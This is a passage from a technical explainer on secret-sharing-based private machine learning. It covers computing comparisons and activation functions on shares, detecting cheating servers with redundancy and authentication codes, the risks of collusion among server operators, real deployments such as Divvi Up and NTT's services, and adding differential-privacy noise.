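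Once the servers have the sign in XOR shares, they have to turn it into a number they can multiply. If server 1 holds the bit p and server 2 holds q, the XOR of the two equals p + q − 2pq, which the servers can compute with one secure multiplication. They then use a second one to multiply the secret by one minus the sign, which gives ReLU.

Exact rescaling uses the same techniques. Dividing 40,000 and 26,406 by 16 gives 2,500 and 1,650, with remainders of 0 and 6. Using shares of bits, the servers find that the remainders add up to less than 16, so there is nothing to carry, and that the shares add up to more than 65,536, so they have to subtract 4,096. The result is exactly 54. ReLU needs much of the same work, so it makes sense to do the two together, and Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues postpone each layer's rescaling until ReLU. This also makes failures rarer with the methods that take less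 work, because ReLU has already turned the negative numbers into zeros, and a zero almost never fails to rescale.

A sign test can also use numbers that were rescaled incorrectly. The wrong answer in the earlier example, 61,495, differs from 55 by a multiple of 4,096, so the two are equal modulo 4,096. The next multiplication needs shares modulo 65,536, but a comparison can use shares modulo 4,096. Zhou and colleagues use this to improve Bicoptor, a two-round sign test for three servers that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) built on SecureML's rescaling.

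They also test only seven of each number's 64 bits. The highest bits repeat the sign, and the lowest matter only for numbers close to zero, where a mistake barely changes ReLU's output. Together, the changes cut the traffic for one ReLU from 8,768 bits to 704, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on most of the networks they tested.

### Using a small garbled circuit

Two servers can test the sign of a secret-shared value with a garbled circuit, which one server prepares and the other evaluates. Mohassel and Zhang's circuit adds the two shares and outputs only the sign bit, split between the servers. The servers then use oblivious transfer to multiply the bit by the secret, since doing that inside the circuit would take many more gates.

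With garbled circuits, the number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the numbers, but each AND gate adds a lot of traffic. A circuit that Mohassel and Zhang use for logistic regression has 127 AND gates. With 128-bit keys, each activation takes about four kilobytes of traffic, whereas a multiplication with a triple takes 16 bytes per server. In their neural network, the garbled circuits for ReLU took up most of the online training time.

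Servers can also replace ReLU with squaring, which needs only one multiplication per number. In a test on handwritten digits, this lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1% and made the online phase much faster, but the servers had to prepare more multiplication triples beforehand.

### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing moves most of the work of a comparison to a setup phase before the data arrive. A dealer, such as a third server, picks a random mask r and splits the function "is the opened number minus r negative?" into two keys, one for each server. When the servers reach the activation function, they open the secret plus r. Each server then evaluates its key on the opened number and gets a share of the answer.

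Suppose the servers compute modulo 16 again, with a secret of 9 (standing for −7) and a mask of 12. They open 9 + 12 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. Adding the mask to the non-negative numbers 0 to 7 gives 12, 13, 14, 15, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The opened 5 isn't among them, so the secret is negative.

Neither server may know that list, because the list would reveal the mask. The simplest solution is a 16-entry table that holds the right answer for each number the servers could open. The dealer splits each entry into two random bits whose XOR is the answer, and gives each server one column of bits. Each server looks up entry 5 in its own column, and the two bits they find are shares of the answer.

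For 64-bit numbers, such a table would have 2^64 entries. Function secret sharing compresses each column into a key whose size grows with the number of bits, not the number of entries. This compression makes the security computational, as with the random seeds that data owners send.

In the online phase, each server sends one number per comparison, in a single round of messages. As with triples, the dealer must not collude with either server. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models, also makes key size independent of the mask, because the size could otherwise reveal the mask.

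Like a triple, each mask can be used for only one number. If the servers reused the mask 12 for a secret of 3, they would open 15, and both could see that this secret is 10 higher than the previous one. A new mask also needs new keys, because the old keys contain the old mask. The drug–target network has 12,624 comparisons, so with this method each prediction would use up at least that many masks and their keys.

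Some layers also require comparisons in sequence. Max pooling, for example, keeps the largest number in a group. To find the largest of 76 numbers, the servers can compare them in pairs, then compare the larger number from each pair, and so on for seven stages. In the drug–target network, each stage takes three rounds, so this layer accounts for 21 of the 37 rounds. Many private systems use average pooling instead, because the servers can add without exchanging messages and then divide by a public number. If they average four numbers, they can write ¼ with only two fractional bits, so the product grows less and rescaling it is less likely to fail.

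### Replacing curves with simple pieces

Logistic regression uses the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Computing it takes an exponential and a division, both of which are slow on shares. A polynomial approximation needs only multiplications and additions, but it grows without limit outside the range it was fitted to, so a few extreme inputs can throw off the training.

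Mohassel and Zhang replaced the sigmoid curve with three straight pieces: 0 for inputs below −½, the input plus ½ for inputs between −½ and ½, and 1 for inputs above ½. The servers need two comparisons to find the right piece. The table shows the accuracy on handwritten digits after training without encryption, which isolates the effect of the approximation.

| Function used in training | Accuracy |
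|---|---|
| Logistic function | 98.64% |
| Three straight pieces | 98.62% |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 42.17% |
| Polynomial of degree 5 | 84.64% |
| Polynomial of degree 10 | 98.54% |

The result for three pieces depends on the formula used to update the weights during training. Mohassel and Zhang used the formula for the original logistic function. With the formula for the new function, accuracy was 97.96%.

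Ma and colleagues handle activation functions in general by splitting them into pieces, each of which can be a low-degree polynomial instead of a straight line. The servers open the masked input once and evaluate two kinds of key on it. One gives them shares of the comparison results, and the other shares of the coefficients for the piece that contains the secret. The servers then calculate the polynomial with multiplication triples, without learning which piece they used.

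GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many language models, suits this approach because it differs noticeably from ReLU only near zero. The difference is at most 0.17 and is below 0.005 for inputs above 3 or below −3. The servers can therefore calculate GELU as ReLU plus a polynomial correction near zero.

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, it gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The exponentials of large scores could exceed the range of fixed-point numbers, so the servers can first subtract the largest score from every score, which keeps each exponential between 0 and 1 without changing the probabilities. To do this on shares, they use a series of comparisons to find the largest score, then compute one exponential per score and a division.

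Mohassel and Zhang instead replaced the exponential with ReLU. The same scores then give 0.667, 0.333 and 0, which is fairly close. For scores of 12, 11 and 10, softmax gives the same probabilities as before, because it depends only on the differences between scores, but the ReLU version gives 0.364, 0.333 and 0.303. Their protected network reached 93.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, while an ordinary network with softmax reached 94.5%.

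Servers can divide using only multiplications and subtractions. To find 1/3, for example, they can start from a guess such as 0.3 and repeatedly replace the guess y with y × (2 − 3y). This gives 0.33 and then 0.3333, roughly doubling the number of correct digits each time. *Divisions and Square Roots with Tight Error Analysis from Newton–Raphson Iteration* (2023) develops this method for secret-shared fixed-point numbers, and a similar rule works for square roots. The first guess has to be reasonably close, so the servers need to know roughly how large the hidden divisor is, which often means converting it to bits. A survey by Tamir Tassa and Arthur Zamarin, also titled *SoK* and last revised in August 2026, gives versions that avoid this conversion.

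Normalisation keeps the numbers in a network within a steady range, and some types are harder to compute on shares than others. Batch normalisation, common in image recognition, uses averages and spreads from training. The model's owner can combine these into a single factor in advance, so at inference the servers need only one multiplication per number. Layer normalisation, which language models use, depends on the spread of the current input, so the servers must calculate one divided by a square root on shares every time.

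Santos and colleagues use compressed look-up tables for activation functions. Ma and colleagues build softmax and layer normalisation from piecewise approximations of exponentials, reciprocals and inverse square roots, and they report that accuracy held up on BERT and GPT-style language models.

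## What if a server cheats?

The methods for multiplying and comparing give correct results only if every server follows the protocol. A server that breaks the rules can change a prediction with one addition. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death at 0.25, which the servers store as 4 (with four fractional bits) modulo 65,536:

- With honest shares, 40,000 + 25,540 = 65,540, which is 4, or 0.25.
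- If server 2 adds 8 to its share, 40,000 + 25,548 = 65,548, which is 12, or 0.75.

The hospital can't notice, because any number is a valid additive share. Server 2 can also interfere earlier. When the servers multiplied 12 by 5 with a triple, Server 2 could have added 1 to its share of the opened difference e, and the servers would have ended up with shares of 13 × 5 = 65.

According to *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of private inference for the type of network behind language models, a participant who refuses to send data stops the inference without endangering privacy. Other kinds of cheating can endanger it. If server 2 adds 1,000 instead of 1, and the servers work modulo 65,536, the product becomes 1,012 × 5 = 5,060. Someone who sees the correct output, 60, can't tell whether it came from 12 × 5 or 15 × 4, but someone who sees 5,060 and knows about the extra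 1,000 can work out both the weight and the measurement. The attacker would have to run a server and also receive the output, two roles the university held in the Munich–Rome pilot.

### Spotting a wrong Shamir share

The recipient can detect a wrong Shamir share if there are more shares than are needed to rebuild the secret. Five servers held the shares 14, 25, 9, 28 and 20 of the secret 7, with a corruption threshold t of 2. Suppose server 3 sends 10 instead of 9. The first three shares now give 3 × 14 − 3 × 25 + 10 = −23, which is 8 modulo 31. The parabola through those three points does not pass through the other two, so the recipient knows that at least one share is wrong.

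If one server cheats, the recipient can also tell which one. The original parabola still passes through four of the five points. No other parabola does, because any two groups of four have at least three points in common, and two different parabolas share at most two. If two servers cheat, the recipient can see that the shares don't fit together but not which three are honest. Only the three honest points are certain to lie on the original parabola, and every other group of three lies on a parabola too.

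The same reasoning gives two general limits:

- If t is below n/2, at least t + 1 shares are honest. They fix the curve, and any altered share falls off it, so the recipient can detect cheating.
- If t is below n/3, at least 2t + 1 honest shares lie on the right curve. A wrong curve can pass through at most t honest shares and t false ones, so the recipient can correct the errors. With seven servers and two cheaters, the right parabola passes through at least five points and a wrong one through at most four.

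Multiplication uses up this redundancy. With five servers and a threshold of two, all five products are needed to determine the product curve, so a false product gives a wrong answer without creating an inconsistency that would reveal it. Correcting t false products directly takes more than 4t servers. Touat and colleagues' GISKARD system combines model updates on Shamir shares. They give its multiplication protocol as one reason for assuming that fewer than a quarter of participants are corrupt.

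Replicated shares are redundant because several servers hold each piece. With three servers, server 1 can ask both of the others for the piece it lacks. If their answers differ, it can tell that one of them sent a wrong value, but not which one. With four servers and a threshold of one, three servers hold each piece, so the fourth can take a majority vote.

### When the dealer cheats

These checks assume that the original shares were correct. A dishonest dealer (the party who splits the secret) can hand out points that don't all lie on one curve. For example, the line 4 + 3z gives four servers the shares 7, 10, 13 and 16. If the dealer gives server 4 a 17 instead, servers 1 and 2 rebuild the secret 4, while servers 3 and 4 get 4 × 13 − 3 × 17 = 1. Servers often act as dealers too, because in degree reduction each server splits its product into new shares.

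Verifiable secret sharing, which Benny Chor, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Baruch Awerbuch introduced in 1985, lets the holders confirm that their shares belong to one definite secret. GISKARD uses a version by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, in which each server gets a whole curve instead of a point. With a threshold of one, the dealer might pick

F(x, y) = 4 + 3x + 3y + 2xy (modulo 31)

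and send server i the line F(x, i). Server 1 gets 7 + 5x, server 2 gets 10 + 7x, server 3 gets 13 + 9x and server 4 gets 16 + 11x. The heights at x = 0 are the ordinary shares of 4. Swapping x and y doesn't change F, so server 1's line at x = 2 must equal server 2's line at x = 1, and both are 17. Each pair of servers compares one such value, which tells them nothing new because both already know it.

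If the dealer sends server 4 the line 17 + 11x, server 4 gets 28 where server 1 has 27, and its values also disagree with those of the other two servers. The dealer must then publish the disputed values. If more than t servers still object, at least one of them is honest, so the group discards the sharing.

In Paul Feldman's 1987 alternative, the dealer publishes a public number raised to the power of each coefficient. Each server can then check its own share without comparing values with the others. It is hard to recover a large random coefficient from its published form, but if the secret is a patient's age, anyone can find it by trying every possible age. Torben Pedersen later fixed this by hiding the secret with a second random polynomial.

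### Authentication codes for shares

Two servers with additive shares have no spare shares to compare. The SPDZ protocol, which Ivan Damgård, Valerio Pastro, Nigel Smart and Sarah Zakarias published in 2012, instead attaches a message authentication code to every secret. The code is the secret multiplied by a random key, α, that neither server knows. The servers hold additive shares of all three numbers, in this example modulo 31:

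| | Value | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret x | 12 | 20 | 23 |
| Key α | 9 | 25 | 15 |
| Code αx | 15 | 4 | 11 |

To open x, the servers exchange their shares and get 12. Each server then subtracts 12 times its share of the key from its share of the code. Server 1 gets 4 − 300 = −296, which is 14 modulo 31, and server 2 gets 11 − 180 = −169, which is 17. These add up to 31, which is 0, so the servers accept the 12.

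Suppose server 2 sends 26 instead of 23, so that server 1 sees 15. Server 1's check number becomes 4 − 375 = −371, which is 1 modulo 31. Server 2 has to supply 30 to make the total zero, but it can't calculate that number without server 1's share of the key. A guess succeeds one time in 31. With a prime near 2^61, as in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, a guess succeeds about once in two billion billion attempts.

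A server that saw the 1 first could reply with 30. Each server therefore commits to its check number by sending a hash of the number combined with a random string, and reveals the number only after both hashes have arrived.

The codes remain valid through the calculation. Adding two codes gives the code of the sum. Multiplying with a triple is a weighted sum, so products get codes too if the triples have them. The servers can check thousands of opened values together by testing one random weighted sum of them.

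A hospital can't make a code for its own data x because it doesn't know the key, so the servers reveal to it a random number r that already has a code. The hospital announces x − r, and the servers add this public number to their shares of r to get shares of x.

### Why the codes are weaker modulo a power of two

In arithmetic modulo 16, a cheating server can add 8 to a secret and leave its authentication code unchanged. The correct code would change by 8α, where α is the key. This is 0 modulo 16 whenever α is even, so the server passes the check half the time. Modulo a prime, every number except zero has an inverse, so for any nonzero error in the secret and any change to the code, only one key would let the server pass.

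*SPDZ2k* (Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, 2018) fixed this by computing with extra bits and guaranteeing that only the lower bits are correct. For four-bit secrets with four extra bits, the servers compute modulo 256 and choose the key at random from 16 possibilities. An error of 8 now changes the correct code by a different amount for each key, so the cheater has to guess the key and succeeds one time in 16. An error of 128 would still pass for half of the keys, but it doesn't affect the lower four bits.

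With s extra bits, a cheater can get a false value past a single check with probability at most 2^−s. When the servers check many values together, the bound is slightly weaker, about 2^−59 for 64 extra bits. Using 64 extra bits also means the servers compute on 128-bit numbers, which loses some of the speed advantage of 64-bit arithmetic.

Cramer and colleagues estimated that making their triples takes roughly twice the traffic of MASCOT, a similar protocol for prime moduli. A later implementation still showed noticeable speedups, particularly for comparisons and fixed-point arithmetic, according to Abspoel, Cramer and Escudero, two of whom helped design the protocol.

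### Using up one triple to check another

A code doesn't reveal a triple that was wrong from the start. If c is one more than a × b and its code matches the wrong c, every check passes and the product comes out one too high.

The simplest defence is to open some triples at random and keep the rest. But if a cheater spoils one triple in 1,000 and the servers open half of them, the bad triple survives half the time. A stricter method, which *SoK* by De Viti and colleagues calls sacrifice, uses one triple to test another. Suppose the servers want to check the triple 5, 6 and 30 with the help of 4, 7 and 28, modulo 31:

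1. Once both triples are fixed, the servers jointly pick a random number, say 3.
2. They open 3 × 5 − 4 = 11 and 6 − 7 = −1.
3. They use their shares to calculate 3 × 30 − 28 + 1 × 4 − 11 × 7 + 11 and open the result, which is 0.

If the first triple had contained 1 instead of 30, the result would have been 6. Errors in the two triples can cancel out for only one choice of the random number, so a cheater escapes at most one time in 31. The servers then discard the second triple, because the opened numbers link its hidden values to those of the first.

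A cheater can also learn secret bits from whether the check passes. When servers make triples with oblivious transfer, server 1 offers two messages for each bit of server 2's number. Server 1 can spoil only the message that server 2 would pick if the bit were 1. If the triple passes the check, server 1 knows that the bit was 0. Cramer and colleagues combine several candidate triples with random weights before the check, so that learning one bit reveals almost nothing about the final number.

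### What happens after a server cheats

Protocols that withstand malicious servers offer different guarantees about the result:

| Guarantee | What happens if a server cheats |
|---|---|
| Security with abort | The honest servers stop with an error, but the cheater may already have the result |
| Identifiable abort | The honest servers stop and agree on the name of at least one cheater |
| Fairness | Either everyone gets the result or nobody does |
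| Guaranteed output | Everyone entitled to the result gets it, whatever the cheater does |

SPDZ provides only security with abort, so a malicious operator could block a hospital's predictions indefinitely by spoiling every run. Identifying the cheater helps because the other operators can replace it or sue. Koti, Patra and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tetrad* that fairness makes cheating less attractive, since a server that forces a stop wastes its own computing time and learns nothing. They recommend guaranteed output for uses such as healthcare, where a failed run could do harm.

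Guaranteeing output generally requires an honest majority. If t of the n servers may go silent, the remaining n − t must be able to finish without them. When t is at least n/2, a group of n − t servers could consist entirely of corrupt ones, and that group could compute and open anything that n − t honest servers could, including the private data. With two servers, for example, a server that could finish alone could also read all the private data alone.

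De Viti and colleagues state this rule correctly when they discuss servers that repeatedly force a stop. They reverse it in their later advice on choosing a threat model, where they list fairness and guaranteed output as features of dishonest-majority protocols.

Three servers can guarantee output if at most one is corrupt, but they need a broadcast channel to stop a cheater from sending different messages to the other two. Koti and colleagues explain that with four servers, the other three can compare what they received and take the majority.

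Some protocols guarantee output by identifying a server that must be honest and giving it all the data to finish the computation. Dalskov, Escudero and Keller object in *Fantastic Four* that this puts sensitive data in one place, and they designed a four-server protocol that always finishes without doing so. Their objection is strong for medical data, since a server that has followed the protocol so far may still keep a copy.

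### The cost with three or four servers

Four servers can catch a cheater with little extra traffic because they hold duplicate pieces. If server 1 sends server 2 a value that server 3 can calculate for itself, servers 2 and 3 can compare a single hash of all such values at the end. The four-server protocol in *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (Harth-Kitzerow and Carle, 2022) sends five numbers per multiplication and is secure against one malicious server, compared with three numbers for three semi-honest servers. It did more than 600 million 64-bit multiplications per second on a 25-gigabit local network. Adding mathematical proofs can also secure three-server protocols against cheating with almost no extra traffic, but in a benchmark the paper cites, the version for power-of-two arithmetic did only 22 multiplications per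 second.

Dalskov and colleagues compared protocols on whole machine-learning tasks, including training on handwritten digits and running image-recognition networks. Their four-server protocol with abort performed about as well as an efficient three-server protocol that assumes semi-honest servers. However, the operators have to find a fourth organisation, and any two of the four can still read the data if they collude.

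Koti and colleagues tested two versions of Tetrad, one fair and one with guaranteed output, on four Google Cloud machines in Australia, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Western Europe. Connections ran at 40 megabytes per second, with round trips of 62 to 275 milliseconds. The table gives traffic and total running time, including preparation, for the faster variants.

| Task | Fair | Guaranteed output |
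|---|---|---|
| One prediction, small network (118,000 weights) | 1.58 s, 0.09 MB | 2.57 s, 0.11 MB |
| One prediction, VGG-16 (138 million weights) | 8.44 s, 124 MB | 9.42 s, 151 MB |
| One training step on 128 images, VGG-16 | 182 s, 29.5 GB | 183 s, 35.0 GB |

Guaranteed output adds about a second to every task, probably because the extra checks take a fixed number of trips between continents. That is a large increase for the small network but a negligible one for a training step, although traffic still grows by about a fifth. Both versions withstand one malicious server, so these figures don't show how much Tetrad would save by assuming semi-honest servers.

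*SWIFT* (Koti, Pancholi and colleagues, 2020) reported a three-server protocol that guarantees output and runs as fast as the best fair protocol of the time. Comparisons and rescaling have been harder to protect, and Li and colleagues cut the time that malicious security adds to these operations by more than 67%.

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extended three-server protection against cheating to the language models BERT and GPT-2. Its online phase was at least as fast as those of four systems that assume semi-honest servers. This comparison favours *Mosformer* because the online phase excludes preparing and sending the keys for function secret sharing. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* assumes in its modelling that protection against cheating takes 2.2 times the key volume and twice the evaluation work, though these factors weren't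 measured.

The overhead of protecting against cheating also depends on the number of servers. In *SMASH*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier maliciously secure systems slow down severely on large language models, partly because traffic for activation functions grows with the square of the number of servers. Their own system, in which this traffic grows in proportion to the number of servers, ran up to 18.9 times faster than existing ones.

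### Honest calculation on dishonest data

Malicious security guarantees the result that a trusted third party would have computed from the same inputs, so it doesn't protect against a hospital that submits false records. The owner of a model can likewise secret-share the weights of a smaller model than the one it advertised, and the servers will compute that model's predictions correctly.

Touat and colleagues distinguish attacks on the protocol in federated learning, such as malformed shares, from model poisoning, in which a participant follows the protocol but submits a harmful update. Verifiable sharing and error correction stop only the attacks on the protocol. To limit poisoning, the servers need to combine updates in a Byzantine-robust way, meaning one that still works when some participants behave arbitrarily. If five hospitals submit 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 100 for one weight, the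 average is 20.16 but the median is 0.2. GISKARD computes the median on shares.

The formal definition that Touat and colleagues use requires the squared distance between the combined update and the honest participants' average to stay within a fixed multiple of the spread among honest updates. An attacker therefore has more room when hospitals treat different kinds of patients, because their honest updates vary more. If four honest hospitals submit 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, a fifth can move the median to any value between 0.1 and 0.5 by submitting a number that looks ordinary.

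## What if the servers collude, and what stops them?

Authentication codes and spare shares can detect when a server changes a number, but no check detects a server copying its shares and giving them away. For example, anyone who has both shares of the patient's temperature from the earlier example, 51,203 and 14,949, can add them to recover 38.5 °C. Any t + 1 servers that pool their shares, where t is the corruption threshold, can likewise recover every record and every weight in the model.

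The protocol can't detect operators who combine their shares outside it. They can swap disks while the servers go on computing correct predictions. If the records later turn up for sale, the hospital can't prove which operators leaked them, or even rule out a theft from its own computers.

The risk also outlasts the computation. No future computer will be able to recover the data from one additive share alone, but the two servers' backups from 2026 could still be combined in 2040, when one operator may have bought the other. The security definitions also count a hacker who breaks into both servers as collusion, the same as two dishonest operators. Geoghegan and colleagues warn in their draft internet standard that two servers can also defeat privacy by accident. This could happen if both sent error logs containing shares to the same monitoring company.

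### Choosing the number of servers

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each server and getting its shares, independently of the others. With two servers and additive shares, the attacker needs both, so the chance of recovering the data is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. With three servers, any two of which can rebuild the data, the attacker gets exactly two with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125% and all three with probability 0.0125%, or about 0.73% in total. With five servers and a threshold of two, the attacker needs three, and the chance is about 0.12%.

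The last column of the table shows the opposite risk, that the servers lose too many shares to rebuild the data, assuming each server has a 5% chance of losing its shares.

| Servers | Needed to rebuild | Attacker can read the data | Nobody can rebuild the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.40% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

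Adding servers without raising t makes privacy worse, because the attacker has more groups of servers to choose from. The four-server protocols that catch a cheater efficiently are more than five times as exposed to collusion as a two-server system. Five servers do well in both columns, but they require five organisations, and the simplest way to multiply Shamir shares needs all five online. If each server is independently offline 5% of the time, at least one is offline 23% of the time.

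The ranking also depends on the 5% chance that each server is compromised. If that chance is above about 12%, two servers are safer than five with a threshold of two. At 20%, for example, the risk is 4% with two servers and 5.8% with five.

### Why servers may fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one compromise doesn't make another more likely. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a single event that exposes every server. The risk then rises from 0.25% to about 1.25% with two servers and from 0.12% to 1.1% with five, and adding more servers cannot bring it below 1%.

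If servers store unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage company, that company could reconstruct the data, as Geoghegan and colleagues point out. Operators can encrypt the stored shares with keys the company doesn't have. This doesn't help if the company also hosts the servers, because an ordinary processor needs the unencrypted shares in memory to compute on them.

In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) present a two-server protocol for running decision trees. They suggest using independent cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which they say makes collusion unlikely. Those providers do seem unlikely to collude, but if one company rents both servers, its administrators can log in to both. The protocol detects false results from one malicious server, and Li and Zhang leave security against colluding servers to future work.

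Shared software is harder to avoid. A flaw or a malicious update in a program that both operators run can expose both servers at once. Using two separately written programs that follow the same standard would reduce this risk, but developing the second one costs money.

A common owner can order its staff to combine the shares, and a court with authority over both operators can order them to hand the shares over. Operators in different countries are harder to compel, but distance slows the computation because the servers constantly exchange small messages and each round has to wait for the slowest connection. According to *IOWNオールフォトニクスネットワーク（APN）による低遅延通信を活かした秘密計算でのAI分析環境の実用性を実証* (2025), a technical briefing from the Japanese telecoms group NTT, operators have commonly put all the servers in one data centre for this reason.

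In 2024 NTT connected computing servers in several data centres through its own low-delay optical network, and an AI analysis took a seventh of the time it took on an ordinary network. Separate sites protect against a fire or a burglar, but not against the operator if one company controls them all. Li and Zhang remove the messages between servers by using homomorphic secret sharing, which lets each server compute its part of the answer alone. The servers could therefore be on different continents without slowing the computation. Their method works only for decision trees so far, and each client must first download an encrypted description of part of the model.

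### Who runs the servers

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the website-certificate service Let's Encrypt, runs the private-statistics service Divvi Up. Divvi Up adds up shares sent by apps and browsers. It doesn't train models, but it also needs separate operators to guard against collusion. ISRG runs one server and requires the customer or another provider to run the second.

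Divvi Up's first production user was Horizontal, a ten-person nonprofit that makes Tella, an app for documenting human rights violations. Fernelius and Cook (2023) explain in *Bringing Privacy-respecting Telemetry to Human Rights Defenders* that Horizontal runs the second server and also adds the two partial totals. A government that seized Horizontal's server would find only random-looking numbers. But if Horizontal's own staff wanted to read an activist's data, only Divvi Up's refusal to hand over its shares would stop them.

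Mozilla uses the same arrangement for its Firefox browser. Pitman (2023), in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, describes one server run by Divvi Up and another run by Mozilla, which combines the results. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) relies on reputation, arguing that its partners would have a strong incentive to refuse even if Mozilla tried to persuade them to cheat. This is a reasonable argument for ISRG, because websites use Let's Encrypt only as long as people trust it, but collusion would damage ISRG's reputation only if somebody discovered it.

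Mozilla also writes the browser that splits the data, so it could collect the data unsplit without Divvi Up's help. Firefox's code is public, so outsiders might notice such a change, but they would have no way to notice the two operators pooling their shares.

These operators have disclosed more about who holds the shares than about where the servers run. Mozilla's *Firefox service providers and partners* lists both Divvi Up and, for hosting, Amazon Web Services. If Mozilla and Divvi Up both ran their share-holding servers on Amazon, Amazon could access both. Geoghegan and colleagues' draft ties each upload to its task's settings, so an app could show its users which organisations run the servers and ask for their consent before uploading.

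NTT Docomo Business, formerly NTT Communications, has offered a cloud service called Sekihi for computing statistics on hidden data since 2021. On 24 June 2026 it added an option for training and running AI models, according to クラウド Watch's *NTTドコモビジネス、秘密計算サービス「析秘MPC」で分析AIオプションを提供* (2026). The news site's summary names no other operator, so it is unconfirmed whether anyone outside the company runs one of the computing servers.

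If NTT Docomo Business runs every server, secret sharing protects customers from each other and from a hacker who breaks into one machine, but customers have to trust the company's internal controls, as they would with an ordinary cloud service. NTTドコモビジネス's *秘密分散技術を利用したクラウドストレージサービス「析秘STORAGE」の提供を開始* (2025) describes the company's related storage service, which keeps shares at three distant sites, mainly so that customers don't lose data in a disaster.

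Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) is an example of a common host. In January 2023, it began recruiting universities to try NTT's software for training and running models on NII's own computers (NII, 2023). It later tested the system on its experimental cloud with ten years of course records from one university (NII, 2025). Such trials can measure speed and accuracy, but whoever administers the whole host can access all the shares.

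Little public information is available about cost. Divvi Up's description of its service lists no price, and Internet Society Foundation (2024) reports that the foundation has supported the work. Customers also spend staff time on set-up. Fernelius and Cook quote Horizontal's engineer, who had expected a finished product but found that the two teams had to develop the set-up together.

### Making collusion harder

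Operators can delete the shares when the job is finished, so they cannot pool them later. The data owners cannot check that the shares were deleted.

If the servers must keep the data, they can refresh their shares, which replaces every share without changing the secrets. Suppose the 5% chance of compromise is per year. After ten years without refreshing, each server has a 40% chance of having leaked its shares, and the chance that an attacker can read the data is 16% for two servers and 32% for five with a threshold of two. If the servers refresh every year, so that stolen shares soon become useless, the ten-year risks fall to 2.5% and 1.2%. Refreshing protects against hackers who break into servers one at a time, but not against operators who collude, because they can pool their current shares or keep the old ones.

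Contracts can make collusion expensive, for example by requiring each operator to put down a deposit that it forfeits if it leaks. If detection is unlikely, the penalty has to be very large. If the data are worth $1 million to the operators and the chance of getting caught is 2%, the penalty must exceed $50 million to outweigh the gain. A contract could also reward an operator for reporting that another has proposed a deal, which would make proposing one risky.

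In 2021 Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan proposed traceable secret sharing, which may let a data owner prove in court that a server sold its share. They imagined a buyer who advertises for shares on the internet. The method helps much less when two operators pool their shares privately, because there is no outside buyer through whom to trace them.

Audits can uncover problems that make the 5% calculation misleading, such as two servers sharing a storage company or an administrator, but they can't prove that nobody has copied a disk. A single auditor with full access to both servers could rebuild the data, so the operators should use separate auditors or deny the auditor access to the shares.

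Another proposal is to run one of two servers on protected hardware, so that its operator can't read its shares. The chip can also send data owners a signed description of its software, so they can check that it has no command for exporting shares. The operators then have to break the chip before they can collude. Researchers have repeatedly extracted data from such chips, and an operator that keeps the machine in its own building has the access needed for physical attacks. But if the chip's protection fails, the system is still as safe as one with two ordinary servers. Using the same make of chip on both servers would bring back a common point of failure.

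Data owners get the strongest protection by running a server themselves. If a hospital runs one of the servers and its records are split into additive shares, nobody can rebuild them without that server. This is practical for two or three hospitals, but not for a hundred or for people who use a phone app.

### What the results reveal without any collusion

Suppose the servers report 40 deaths among 100 patients, and a week later, after one patient's record is withdrawn, 39 deaths among the remaining 99. Anyone who knows whose record was withdrawn now knows that this patient died. The servers didn't collude, and a trusted third party that published the same totals would have revealed just as much, so a higher threshold doesn't prevent this leak.

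To guard against this, the servers in Geoghegan and colleagues' protocol count each report only once, release the total for a given group of reports only once, and refuse to release a total that covers too few reports. The draft lets each application set the minimum number of reports, because the right minimum depends on the data and the kind of total.

Requiring a minimum number of reports in each total isn't always enough to protect privacy. In one mode of the protocol, a single server chooses which reports go into a total, and it could choose only reports from one person's phone. If that phone has sent 500 reports, the total would meet a minimum of 500 but describe only one person. To prevent this, the servers can require users to prove their identity and check how many different people each total covers.

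The servers may also learn something from a report's arrival. If an app sends a report only after a sensitive event, the sender's internet address and the time reveal that the event happened, even though the content is hidden. Apps can send reports at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. They can also use a relay that removes the address. Mozilla engaged the network company Fastly to run such a relay for Firefox.

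### Adding noise before anyone sees the result

Differential privacy, the usual protection against such leaks, has an exact definition. Take any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P(result from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other) + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Suppose δ is 0 and someone thinks it equally likely that a patient is or isn't in the data. The result can make them at most 73% sure if ε is 1, and at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1.

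Servers can add the noise while the result is still in shares. Suppose two servers hold 50,000 and 15,576, which are shares of a count of 40 modulo 65,536. Each draws its own random whole number, and they get 2 and −1. They add these to their shares to get 50,002 and 15,575, which add up to 41 modulo 65,536.

Server 1 can subtract its own noise of 2 from the published 41 and get 39, but it still doesn't know the true count because server 2's noise remains. Each server's noise must therefore be large enough to protect privacy on its own. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that privacy then holds even if all but one of the servers are malicious. A malicious server can still ruin the result by adding an enormous number.

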